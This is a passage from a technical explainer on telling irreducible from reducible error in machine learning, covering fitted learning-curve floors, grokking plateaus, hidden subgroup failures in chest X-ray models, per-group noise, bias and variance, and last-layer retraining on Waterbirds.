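When the simulated curve was nearly a power law, the fit correctly found almost no floor. The false floors come from fitting the standard formula to curves of another shape, which it can match only by adding a constant. Nobody knows the true shape of a real learning curve. Ignatov also fitted 117 published curves, and the median floor was 96% of the lowest observed error. The simulation produces the same value from curves with no floor. The published curves may have real floors, but these fits are not evidence of them.

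Fits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs, also suggest that a fitted floor does not measure the Bayes error. If it did, it would be the same whichever resource was on the horizontal axis. Fits against parameter count and two measures of response time gave floors of 8.5%, 11.2% and 12.4%, and no single value lay inside all three 90% confidence intervals. Ignatov adds that these floors are 1.4 to 2.1 times the label error that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet. This comparison is weaker evidence, because that study probably counted far too few wrong labels.

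### Different samples and solvers, different floors

Even if the standard formula is right, repeating an experiment can change the estimated floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They drew several independent samples of 128 training runs and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed well near the measured sizes, but their floors varied widely. They conclude that an estimate of the floor is unreliable until the curve has begun to level off.

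The choice of floor can decide which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the usual architecture for language models. One version rescales the numbers passing through the network before each main step (pre-norm), and the other rescales them after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better over the sizes they explored. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes they had not tested. When both versions shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

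Sharing a floor is sensible if both versions predict the same text and neither has a lasting bias, but that is an assumption. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for image-and-text models, also fits them with a common floor. It presents this as an assumption about the curves and does not claim that its measurements determine the floor.

The fitting program adds its own uncertainty. On simulated data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best achievable fitting loss. At 300 times the computing power of the largest simulated run, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. For four published sets of training runs, the researchers ran a version of the standard routine and then searched for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well. The most and least optimistic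 of these differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the routine had stopped short of the best fit, with a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the minimum.

In a simpler simulation with one resource, Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped all the parameter values that fitted reasonably well. These values formed a long, curved region in which changes in the scale and the exponent could offset a change in the floor. The two curves in the worked example have the same trade-off. One has a floor of 8% and an exponent of 0.5, and the other has no floor and an exponent of 0.04.

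Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a partial remedy. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates a limit on how well any values in each box could fit. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-best fit and splits the others, until it has a range guaranteed to contain the predictions of all near-best fits. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one number. But the guarantee assumes the standard formula, so it does not protect against the false floors in Ignatov's simulation.

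### Floors that move while the Bayes error stays the same

A fitted floor that changes when the task does not must contain something besides Bayes error. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, found such floors in a study of more than 4,800 experiments with image networks. Researchers had first trained each network on a very large collection of photographs, a stage called pre-training, and then adapted it to a smaller task such as recognising car models or types of tissue. Abnar and colleagues related the two errors by

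$$e_{\text{task}} = k\,(e_{\text{pre-training}})^{\alpha} + e_{\text{IR}}$$

so $e_{\text{IR}}$ is the error that would remain on the smaller task if the error on the pre-training data fell to zero. For many tasks it was well above zero.

Abnar and colleagues conclude that the floor reflects the amount of task data and the mismatch between the two stages, as well as any Bayes error from noisy labels or ambiguous images in the smaller tasks. For the same task, the floor changed considerably with the choice of pre-training collection and tended to fall as the network received more labelled examples. Neither change affects the task's Bayes error.

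They also showed directly that some of the error was avoidable. A network processes an image in a series of layers, and developers usually attach the new classifier to the last one. On a colorectal tissue image task where improvement stopped early, a classifier attached to the fifth or sixth layer did better than one attached to the last. The network had computed useful information about the tissue and then lost some of it in later layers.

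This study's curve is a function of pre-training error instead of the number of training examples, so its floor is not quite the $e_\infty$ of a learning curve. But the same argument applies. If the floor moves when only the method changes, it is not a property of the task.

### A plateau above a known floor

Khorasani and colleagues knew the exact label probabilities of their generated images, so they could check a plateau against the true irreducible error. For the images of cats, dogs and wild animals, the irreducible cross-entropy was 0.012 nats. They trained two networks on increasing numbers of images: ResNet-18, which scans an image with small filters, and a Vision Transformer, which compares patches from across the image. Adding 0.012 to each reducible loss in their results gives the total loss that an ordinary developer would see.

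| Training images | ResNet-18, reducible | ResNet-18, total | Vision Transformer, reducible | Vision Transformer, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.172 | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.117 | 0.129 |

The Vision Transformer's loss stopped falling after 10,000 images, even with four times as much data. A developer who saw only the total loss would estimate a floor near 0.13 nats, more than ten times the true value. About nine tenths of the remaining loss was reducible, and ResNet-18 removed most of that reducible loss using the same images.

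ResNet-18's total loss fell by only 0.007 nats between 10,000 and 40,000 images, which looks almost flat on a plot that starts at 0.172, but that drop removed a fifth of the remaining reducible loss. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern more generally: reducible error kept falling along a power law while the total seemed to level off. They say the total looks flat because irreducible error dominates it at large sizes. Their ResNet-18 figures don't support this, because the reducible loss at 40,000 images is still twice the irreducible loss.

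Slow improvement is probably the better explanation. For four of the five networks in a related experiment, the exponent of the reducible loss was between 0.03 and 0.04. At 0.03, ten times as much data removes only 7% of the reducible loss, so most of that loss would look irreducible.

Knowing the floor also lets us test the three-point formula. Applied to ResNet-18's total loss at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, it gives a floor of −0.20 nats, which is impossible. The measured loss fell faster between 1,000 and 10,000 images than the standard formula allows for any positive floor.

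A plateau over dataset size can also end. In a harder version with 1,000 object classes, where the irreducible loss was 0.10 nats, the networks' reducible loss stopped falling between about 2,000 and 10,000 images, then fell again up to 45,000. One small network, MobileNet, got worse in the middle of the range before it improved. A developer with only 10,000 images would have seen no sign of the later progress.

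These results come from synthetic data, and the exact probabilities hold only for that data. The animal pictures have three classes and almost no ambiguity, so they provide little evidence about tasks where noise makes up most of the error. They are also smoother than real photographs, with only 56–69% of the variation in texture, which may make some features easier or harder to learn. Khorasani and colleagues used default training settings and did not pre-train the networks. They mention that longer training narrows the remaining gap, so another developer might get the Vision Transformer's error to fall again. That would support the main point, since its plateau was above the floor. The experiment does not measure how often plateaus in practice are above the floor.

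Khorasani and colleagues suggest that developers of ordinary classifiers track a proxy for reducible error, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. This disagreement can mislead, however, because the networks in the hidden-bit problem came to agree without learning the answer.

### Predictions close to the data

Curve fits predict errors near the measured training sizes much better than they predict the floor. Hoiem and colleagues fitted curves to 16 image classifiers, leaving out one training size at a time. Curves fitted to results at 25 to 200 images per class predicted the error at 400 with a typical miss of 0.85 percentage points. The researchers also refitted one network's curve 100 times to slightly different measurements. The predicted floor varied widely, but the predicted error at 400 images per class and the local slope stayed stable.

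They therefore recommend reporting two numbers in place of the three fitted parameters. One is $e_N$, the error at the full dataset size $N$. The other, which they call data-reliance, measures how much the error depends on the amount of data:

$$\beta_N = 2ab\,N^{-a}, \qquad e(dN) \approx e_N + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d} - 1\right)\beta_N$$

Here $d$ is the factor by which the dataset grows, so quadrupling the data lowers the error by about half of $\beta_N$. If two classifiers have the same current error, the one with the higher data-reliance should improve more with additional data.

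In the worked example, doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 would lower the error from 8.40% to 8.28% on the curve with a floor and to 8.16% on the curve without one. A developer deciding whether to pay for the extra labels can expect a small gain under either curve.

Including a floor term often improves such predictions, whatever the term represents. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of a fit to six Pythia language models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the fit's squared error by almost a factor of ten. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) found that a curve with a floor predicted held-out measurements at larger scales better than one without.

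Even so, a fitted curve may predict no better than a crude guess. Ignatov fitted the two thirds of each published curve that took the least compute and predicted the rest. The standard formula missed by 7.4% in the median case, and the same formula without a floor missed by about 20%. But assuming that the error would stay at the nearest measured value missed by only 7.6%, because most of these curves were already so flat that there was little left to predict. Lourie and colleagues had more success where loss was still falling. Curves fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well, provided they had tried hundreds of training settings at each size. With only 4 or 16 settings per size, they saw no regular curve.

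A learning curve can also show that some error is reducible. If error fell between the last two sizes by more than chance would explain, the model had not reached the Bayes error at the earlier size. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that the remaining error is irreducible. A curve for the whole test set can hide a group of inputs on which error is still falling or has never changed, so there is reason to fit each group separately.

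### Plateaus that end with more training

Everything above assumes the developer has trained each model to the end. Even with a fixed dataset, error can also level off during training and then fall again. The best-known case is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking as a model reaching near-perfect accuracy on its training data early and on test data only much later. In between, test accuracy stays poor for a long time.

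Training error does not show whether such a plateau will end. A network that has memorised coin-flip labels also has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, and more training will never improve its test accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If an answer has ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 50%, it gets 0.1% of answers fully right. That rises to 11% at 80% per step and 60% at 95%. A developer who plots cross-entropy as well as the error rate may see that the model was improving all along.

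Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking happens even in linear regression with more weights than training examples, when the developer trains the model by gradient descent with weight decay (a small shrinking of all weights at every step). A simple calculation suggests how the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing can arise. The training data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, so gradient descent never corrects their random starting values. Only weight decay shrinks them, and at 0.01% per step they take about 6,900 steps to halve, long after the model has fitted its training data. Halving the weight decay doubles that time. Xu and colleagues show that the developer can lengthen or eliminate the delay through the training settings, so the data alone don't determine its length.

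Other models behave differently. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) notes that similar learning curves can conceal different reasons for the delay.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) describes a task in which the loss plateaus exactly as it would if the answers were ambiguous. A small transformer sees a string of characters that could go with any of $K$ answers, followed by a two-character selector that determines which one is correct. A model that ignores the selector can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the $K$ answers, which gives a cross-entropy of $\log K$, while a model that uses it can reach zero. In every run, the loss fell to about $\log K$ within a few hundred steps, stayed there, sometimes for thousands more, and then dropped sharply to nearly zero. With 20 possible answers, the plateau was at 3.0 nats. A developer who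 overlooked the selector and calculated the entropy of the answers would have wrongly concluded that the model had reached the theoretical limit.

The length of the plateau depended on the number of training examples, not on the number of possible answers. With 10,000 examples the loss dropped after about 1,600 steps, and with 20,000 it dropped after about 3,950. This can distort a learning curve over dataset size. A developer who stopped every run at 2,500 steps would find the task mostly solved with the smaller dataset and the loss still on the plateau with the larger one, and might conclude that more data had made the task harder.

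Label noise can prolong a plateau even when most of the error is reducible. When Sahasrabudhe replaced 10% of the answers with random ones from the same group of candidates, the model had to process 640,000 examples before the loss dropped, up from 410,000. With 20% replaced, it needed 6.55 million. Higher learning rates also lengthened the plateau, and the highest one tried prevented the drop altogether. These numbers are rough because most come from single runs, and results varied a great deal between random seeds. The model was tiny and the task required it to memorise arbitrary pairs, so the experiment shows that such plateaus are possible, but not that they are common.

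Gopalani and Hu looked inside small transformers during similar plateaus. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, then the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. During the plateau, the model got the first output right, which only requires copying, and filled the rest with repeated numbers. Meanwhile its attention, the mechanism that selects which inputs feed each output, was gradually shifting towards the correct pairs. Strengthening the attention to those pairs tenfold made the model learn sooner, and weakening it prolonged the plateau. Comparing training and test loss would have revealed nothing, because every training step used fresh examples and the two were practically equal throughout.

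They also found the repetition, and a matching loss of variety in internal states, early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. For a real task, however, a developer does not know the correct attention pattern, so they cannot measure progress towards it.

Sahasrabudhe used a check that does not require this knowledge, which was to shuffle the selectors among the inputs at regular intervals and measure the loss again. Early in the plateau, shuffling did not change the loss, so the model was not yet using the selector. The loss with shuffled selectors began to rise about halfway through the plateau, well before the ordinary loss fell.

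A developer in world B could do the same after pairing each dark photograph with a flash photograph. If the error stays at 12%, the developer can shuffle the flash photographs among the inputs and test again. If shuffling changes nothing, the model is ignoring the flash photographs, so its 12% error doesn't show how much they could help.

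## Comparing error and noise across known subgroups

An overall error rate is an average over groups of inputs, weighted by how common each group is. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the test set and the model's error on it is $e_g$, the overall error is

$$e = \sum_g \pi_g\, e_g$$

In world C, the grass model is always right when the animal and the ground match and always wrong when they don't, so its error is 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. In world A, error is 12% in both groups, and the same is true in world B if dark photographs are equally common in both. Splitting the test set by whether the animal and the ground match therefore distinguishes world C from the other two, which a larger test set could not do.

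A model can fail badly on a small subgroup without much effect on its average error. If error on 1% of the data rises from 5% to 50%, overall error rises by 0.45 percentage points. For this reason, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, and says these results are important for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

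### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained to detect pneumothorax and other conditions on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The labels covered 14 conditions but did not record chest drains. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set so that the researchers could score cases with and without drains separately.

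| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUC measures how reliably X-rays with pneumothorax score higher than those without it. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged X-rays that really show the condition.

Doctors had already treated 80% of the pneumothorax cases with a chest drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the network recognised treated patients. The network did much worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled groups on which performance differs.

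### Other reasons for a gap

The drain figures suggest a shortcut but don't prove one, because positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is in each group. Suppose a detector finds 80% of cases and falsely flags 5% of healthy patients in every group. Its positive predictive value is 91% in a group where 40% of patients have the condition and 58% in a group where 8% do. X-rays with a drain are much more likely to show pneumothorax, so some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.60 would appear even without a shortcut.

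The AUC does not have this problem, but untreated cases may be smaller and harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more reliable for X-rays with drains. Erasing only the drain from an image and checking whether the network's score drops would provide stronger evidence.

In their second example, a collection of bone X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the X-rays with that disease were labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. The disease is also subtle on an X-ray, so the low score could reflect bad labels, hard images or both.

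Label quality varies between groups in ordinary photographs too. According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), 65% of the bird classes in ImageNet have fewer than 5% wrong labels, while 40% of the reptile classes have more than 25%.

A developer can allow for such differences by collecting a second label for some items in each group to estimate that group's noise. Suppose a model's true error is 2% on both outdoor and indoor photographs, but the clerk randomly mislabels 1% of the outdoor ones and 25% of the indoor ones.

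| Group | Measured error | Pairs of labels that disagree | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Indoor | 26% | 37.5% | 25% |

From the disagreement rate, the earlier inequality puts the indoor Bayes error at 25% or more. At most 1 of the 26 points is therefore reducible, whereas up to 2 of the 3 outdoor points are. The group with almost nine times the error has less room for improvement. (As before, repeated labels do not reveal a bias that the clerks share.)

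Label errors can also create a failing group where none exists. Suppose cows and grass always go together and the clerk flips 12% of the labels. If the developer forms groups from the recorded labels, every photograph of "grass without a cow" is a mislabelled cow. A model that recognises every cow would then have 0% error on the recorded matches and 100% on the recorded exceptions, the same error rates as the grass model in world C.

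Even a much lower flip rate matters when real exceptions are rare. If 5% of photographs are exceptions and the clerk flips 1% of all labels, about 16% of the recorded exceptions are mislabelled ordinary photographs. Developers should check the labels in a small group before they interpret its error rate.

### Splitting the gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues applied their version of the noise, bias and variance split to the difference between two groups. They were studying discrimination, so their groups are men and women or ethnic groups, but the mathematics holds for any two. If $N_g$, $B_g$ and $V_g$ are the contributions of noise, bias and variance to the error in group $g$, the expected gap is

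$$\Gamma = \big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

For squared error, noise that is equally strong everywhere cancels out. For predictions scored as right or wrong it may not, because the noise at an input $x$ has the weight

$$c(x) = 2\Pr_D\big[\hat y_D(x) = y^*(x)\big] - 1$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the best possible answer and $\hat y_D(x)$ is the answer of a model trained on dataset $D$. The weight is 1 where every retrained model gives the best answer and −1 where none does.

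If the clerk flips 12% of the labels in both groups of world C, the grass model's error falls from 100% to 88% on the exceptions, as in the earlier example, but rises from 0% to 12% where cow and grass match. The measured gap between the groups shrinks from 100 points to 76, so equal label noise makes the wrong rule look less serious. The formula's noise terms for the two groups also differ by 24 points, although the labels are equally unreliable in both. With right-or-wrong scoring, the noise term therefore depends partly on the model.

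Chen and colleagues then prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. The proof takes one step. Setting the gap to zero gives

$$N_1 - N_0 = (B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)$$

Even the best possible classifier, which has no bias or variance, has different error rates across subgroups when their noise levels differ. For example, if the lowest possible error is 2% outdoors and 20% indoors, equalizing the error without changing the inputs means accepting at least 20% in both.

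Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods for image networks reduced accuracy in every group, including the worst-off one. They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst group, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer passes some common tests of equal treatment.

They also argue that a group gap in a large network is almost entirely variance, but neither of their two reasons holds for the question here. The first is that such a network fits its training data nearly perfectly, which they take to remove the bias. But a network can memorise the beach cows in its training set and still misclassify every new beach cow after every retraining, which is bias in the sense of Chen and colleagues. The second is that most image datasets have one label per picture, which they treat as zero noise. Having a single label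 makes noise impossible to measure directly, but does not remove it.

### A learning curve for each group

A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on random resamples of the data. To separate variance from the rest of the gap, Chen and colleagues also fit a learning curve to each group:

$$e_g(n_g) = e_{\infty,g} + b_g\, n_g^{-a_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$. The floor $e_{\infty,g}$ combines the group's Bayes error with any lasting bias, and it is as hard to estimate as any other fitted floor.

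The gap between two groups' errors at one dataset size can be misleading. Suppose the errors are $0.05 + 100/n$ and $0.10 + 50/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples from each group. With 1,000 examples from each, both errors are 15%, so there is no gap. With 10,000, they are 6% and 10.5%. Chen and colleagues show that two such curves can cross up to twice, so a gap can close and open again.

Combining the curves with an estimate of the noise suggests what to try:

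| Pattern | Likely source of the gap | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks as training data grow, and retrained models disagree more in the worse group | Variance | More data, above all from the worse group |
| Both curves are flat, and repeated labels disagree more in the worse group | Noise | More inputs if the items are ambiguous, more careful labelling if the labels are slips |
| Both curves are flat, and repeated labels disagree equally often in both groups | Bias | A different model or different features, or a training mix with more of the worse group |

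A real gap in error between groups may have several sources, as in the first of three datasets that Chen and colleagues analysed. It contains census records of 32,561 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's error was 8.5 points higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 15.4). But among people who earned more than $50,000, it missed 45% of the women and 39% of the men, so which group looks worse off depends on the measure.

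The gap between men and women in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which points to variance. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited data still left a gap of about 4 points. Noise also seemed to differ, as a nearest-neighbour method put the Bayes error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women.

Those noise figures are rough, since another estimator put the men's Bayes error at no more than 4%. Part of the difference is also due to high incomes being rarer among the women. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned more than $50,000, so a program that always predicted a low income would be wrong three times as often for men.

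Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that dividing the "managerial" category more finely could help.

The second dataset contains clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients. A model used the notes to predict who would die in hospital, and its error differed between five ethnic groups. Hispanic and Black patients had almost the same death rate (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different errors. Among patients whose notes suggested cancer, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients categorized as "Other".

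More training data seemed unlikely to reduce the error for cancer patients, so Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more inputs, such as laboratory results and a more detailed history. That remedy suits a gap caused by noise. But the model was a logistic regression on word frequencies, which ignores word order, so a better model of the same notes might also have reduced the error. The flat curve doesn't show whether the gap came from noise or from the model's limitations.

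Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more data for the third dataset, where the task was to predict ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.36 for those reviews and 0.22 for the rest. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that noise did not explain the gap. Floors that low are hard to believe, because they imply that a model with enough data could predict a rating almost exactly from the review's text.

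Chen and colleagues tested directly whether more data would reduce a subgroup's error. They kept 1,939 reviews of books by men in the training data and raised the number of reviews of books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error on women's books fell far below the error on men's. At least part of the original error on women's books was therefore reducible by collecting more reviews of them.

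### Refitting the last layer

Adding reviews changed the model but not the inputs or labels, and the same kind of intervention can test for a shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a version that takes little compute. Most of a neural network turns an input into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to score each class. A network that relies on grass may still compute features of the cow but give them too little weight.

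Their method has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common.

The best-known test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes, 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The smallest of the four training groups has 56 images.

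Kirichenko and colleagues tried the refit on Waterbirds and three other datasets. The table gives accuracies, with the mean weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
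| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of identity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The improvement in the worst group may not all have been reducible error. These groups depend on the label as well as the input, so a refit can improve one group simply by changing how the model guesses. Suppose 10% of dark photographs contain a cow, and nothing in the picture shows which ones. The best answer is always "no cow", which misses every dark cow. After a refit on equal numbers of dark photographs with and without cows, the model might answer "cow" for a random half. Although the model would be no better at telling which photographs contain cows, its error on dark cows, the worst group, would fall from 100% to 50%, while its error on dark photographs without cows would rise from 0% to 50%.

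A safer test is to average the error over all groups that share the same shortcut feature, such as both kinds of bird on land. In Waterbirds, the worst group's error was 25.1% before the refit. An equal mix of that group and the other group on the same background would therefore have had an average error of at least 12.5%, even if the other group made no errors. After the refit, no group's error exceeded 7.1%, so at least 5 points of the original error on that mix were reducible.

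The same calculation works for CelebA, where the average error fell from at least 26.5% to at most 11.7%. For MNLI and CivilComments, the worst-group figures alone are not enough to tell whether the average error fell, because the possible ranges before and after the refit overlap.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports results on a dataset of skin lesion images where a patch served as the shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell considerably, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. Retraining may mostly have made the model more likely to predict "malignant" when there was no patch.

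Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence that the Waterbirds network had learned to recognise the birds. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised the worst group's accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% without any refitting. The same change raised it from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained with no exceptions to the background rule. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features.

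The mean column shows that the refit raised error on the original mix of Waterbirds images from 1.9% to 5.8%. Error rose because the background helps to predict the label in that mix. The refit shows that error is reducible on a balanced mix, but it doesn't show this for the training source.

### What a failed refit leaves open

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why some earlier refits had worked without balanced groups. They varied the ratio of minority to majority items from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data.

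As a control, the developer can refit a second copy of the last layer on held-out data with the same subgroup mix as the training data. If only the balanced refit lowers the error, the improvement came from the balancing, not from the fresh data or the refitting itself.

If refitting a network's last layer barely helps, the remaining error may still be avoidable rather than noise, because the frozen features may be inadequate. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a small network on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining. Refitting its last layer raised minority-group accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%. Training the whole network with a method that focuses on the worst group reached 76.7%, so the refit had left some avoidable minority-group error.

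Chew and Wang trace part of the problem to a step just before the last layer, where many image networks average each feature over the whole image. The bird and the background are in different parts of the image, but averaging mixes their features, and the last layer cannot separate them again. Replacing this step with one that learns which parts of the image to use raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds and from 87.1% to 89.7% on UrbanCars, another dataset with background shortcuts.

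Wrong labels can also spoil the test. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, examined a version of the refit for developers who do not know each item's group. This version gives extra weight to items on which the original network did badly, since many of these are exceptions to the shortcut. Mislabelled items also meet this criterion, so they get extra weight too. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 52.9%.

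Their own method instead gives more weight to training images that resemble a small set with verified labels and known groups. It still reached 85.3% with the same amount of noise, which made nearly a third of the training labels wrong. Much of the other method's 47% error was therefore avoidable.

Noise concentrated in the minority groups was more damaging. Jo and colleagues tested a method that corrects each label by comparing it with those of similar images. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the share of flipped labels in the minority groups rose from 10% to 60%. When more than half of the labels in those groups are wrong, comparing similar images tends to reinforce the errors.

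*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) likewise found only a small loss when up to 40% of the labels outside its group-labelled set were wrong. It recommends spending a limited labelling budget on that set. For the refit test, this means checking the labels of the balanced data first. The test labels need checking too, because Waterbirds is known to contain wrong ones, and some of the 7.1% error left after the original refit may come from them rather than from the network.

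Training a model further on ordinary data cannot replace refitting it on data where the shortcut fails. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a chest X-ray network that relied on annotation marks in 61.5% of 200 images. The figure was 61.0% after fine-tuning the last layers and 62.5% after fine-tuning the whole network. The paper recommends removing the marks from the training images.

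### How many examples a small group needs

All these comparisons depend on having enough test items in the smallest group. With $n_g$ items, the standard error of a group's error rate is $\sqrt{e_g(1-e_g)/n_g}$, and the standard error of the gap between two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e_0(1-e_0)}{n_0}+\frac{e_1(1-e_1)}{n_1}}$$

If one group is much larger, the second term dominates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly $7.8\,e_1(1-e_1)/d^2$ items from the small group. Suppose error is 12% on everything else and the small group makes up 1% of the data:

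| True error in the small group | Items needed from the group | Size of a random test set |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| 17% | 440 | 44,000 |
| 22% | 130 | 13,000 |
| 50% | 14 | 1,400 |

A test set of ordinary size can therefore reveal a wrong rule that fails half the time on a rare group, but not a modest difference in noise between groups.

In a borderline case from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones, missing about four. At the overall rate, it would have missed 0.7 on average, and the chance of missing four or more would be about 0.6%. That would look convincing if the researchers had reported only one group, but they reported nine. Testing nine independent groups at the 5% level gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by nine, which gives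 0.56%, and the result for subtle fractures narrowly fails to meet it.

Small groups can even reverse the expected result. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, doctors had a balanced accuracy of 77% for pneumothorax findings on good-quality X-rays and 99% on poor-quality ones. Both groups had few positive cases, and the study advises caution.

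A developer who can recognise the group in advance does not need the huge random test set. Finding 440 photographs of cows on beaches takes much less work than labelling 44,000 photographs and hoping that 1% show a cow on a beach. But this requires a record of what defines the group, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical datasets often lack it. For example, nobody had recorded the chest drains until a radiologist noticed them among the errors.

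## Testing whether the remaining errors are predictable

A developer can compare only the subgroups that someone has thought of, but a second model can search for a pattern in the first model's mistakes without being told which subgroups to check. If the remaining error is noise, the second model cannot find one kind of pattern.

Code the label $Y$ as 1 for cow and 0 for no cow, and let $f(X)$ be the model's probability of a cow in photograph $X$. The residual is $Y - f(X)$. If the model gives the true average outcome for every input, then

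$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,g(X)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } g$$

The residuals average zero among photographs identical to $x$, and they still average zero after each is multiplied by the same number, $g(x)$. Nothing in the photograph predicts whether the labels will be above or below the model's probability on average.

The converse also holds. If the true probability is $f_\star(X)$ and the model predicts a different probability $f(X)$, setting $g = f_\star - f$ makes the left side $\mathbb{E}[(f_\star - f)^2]$, which is positive and equals the reducible part of the squared error. For every wrong model, there is therefore some $g$ that makes the left side nonzero, but a developer who does not know $f_\star$ has to search for it.

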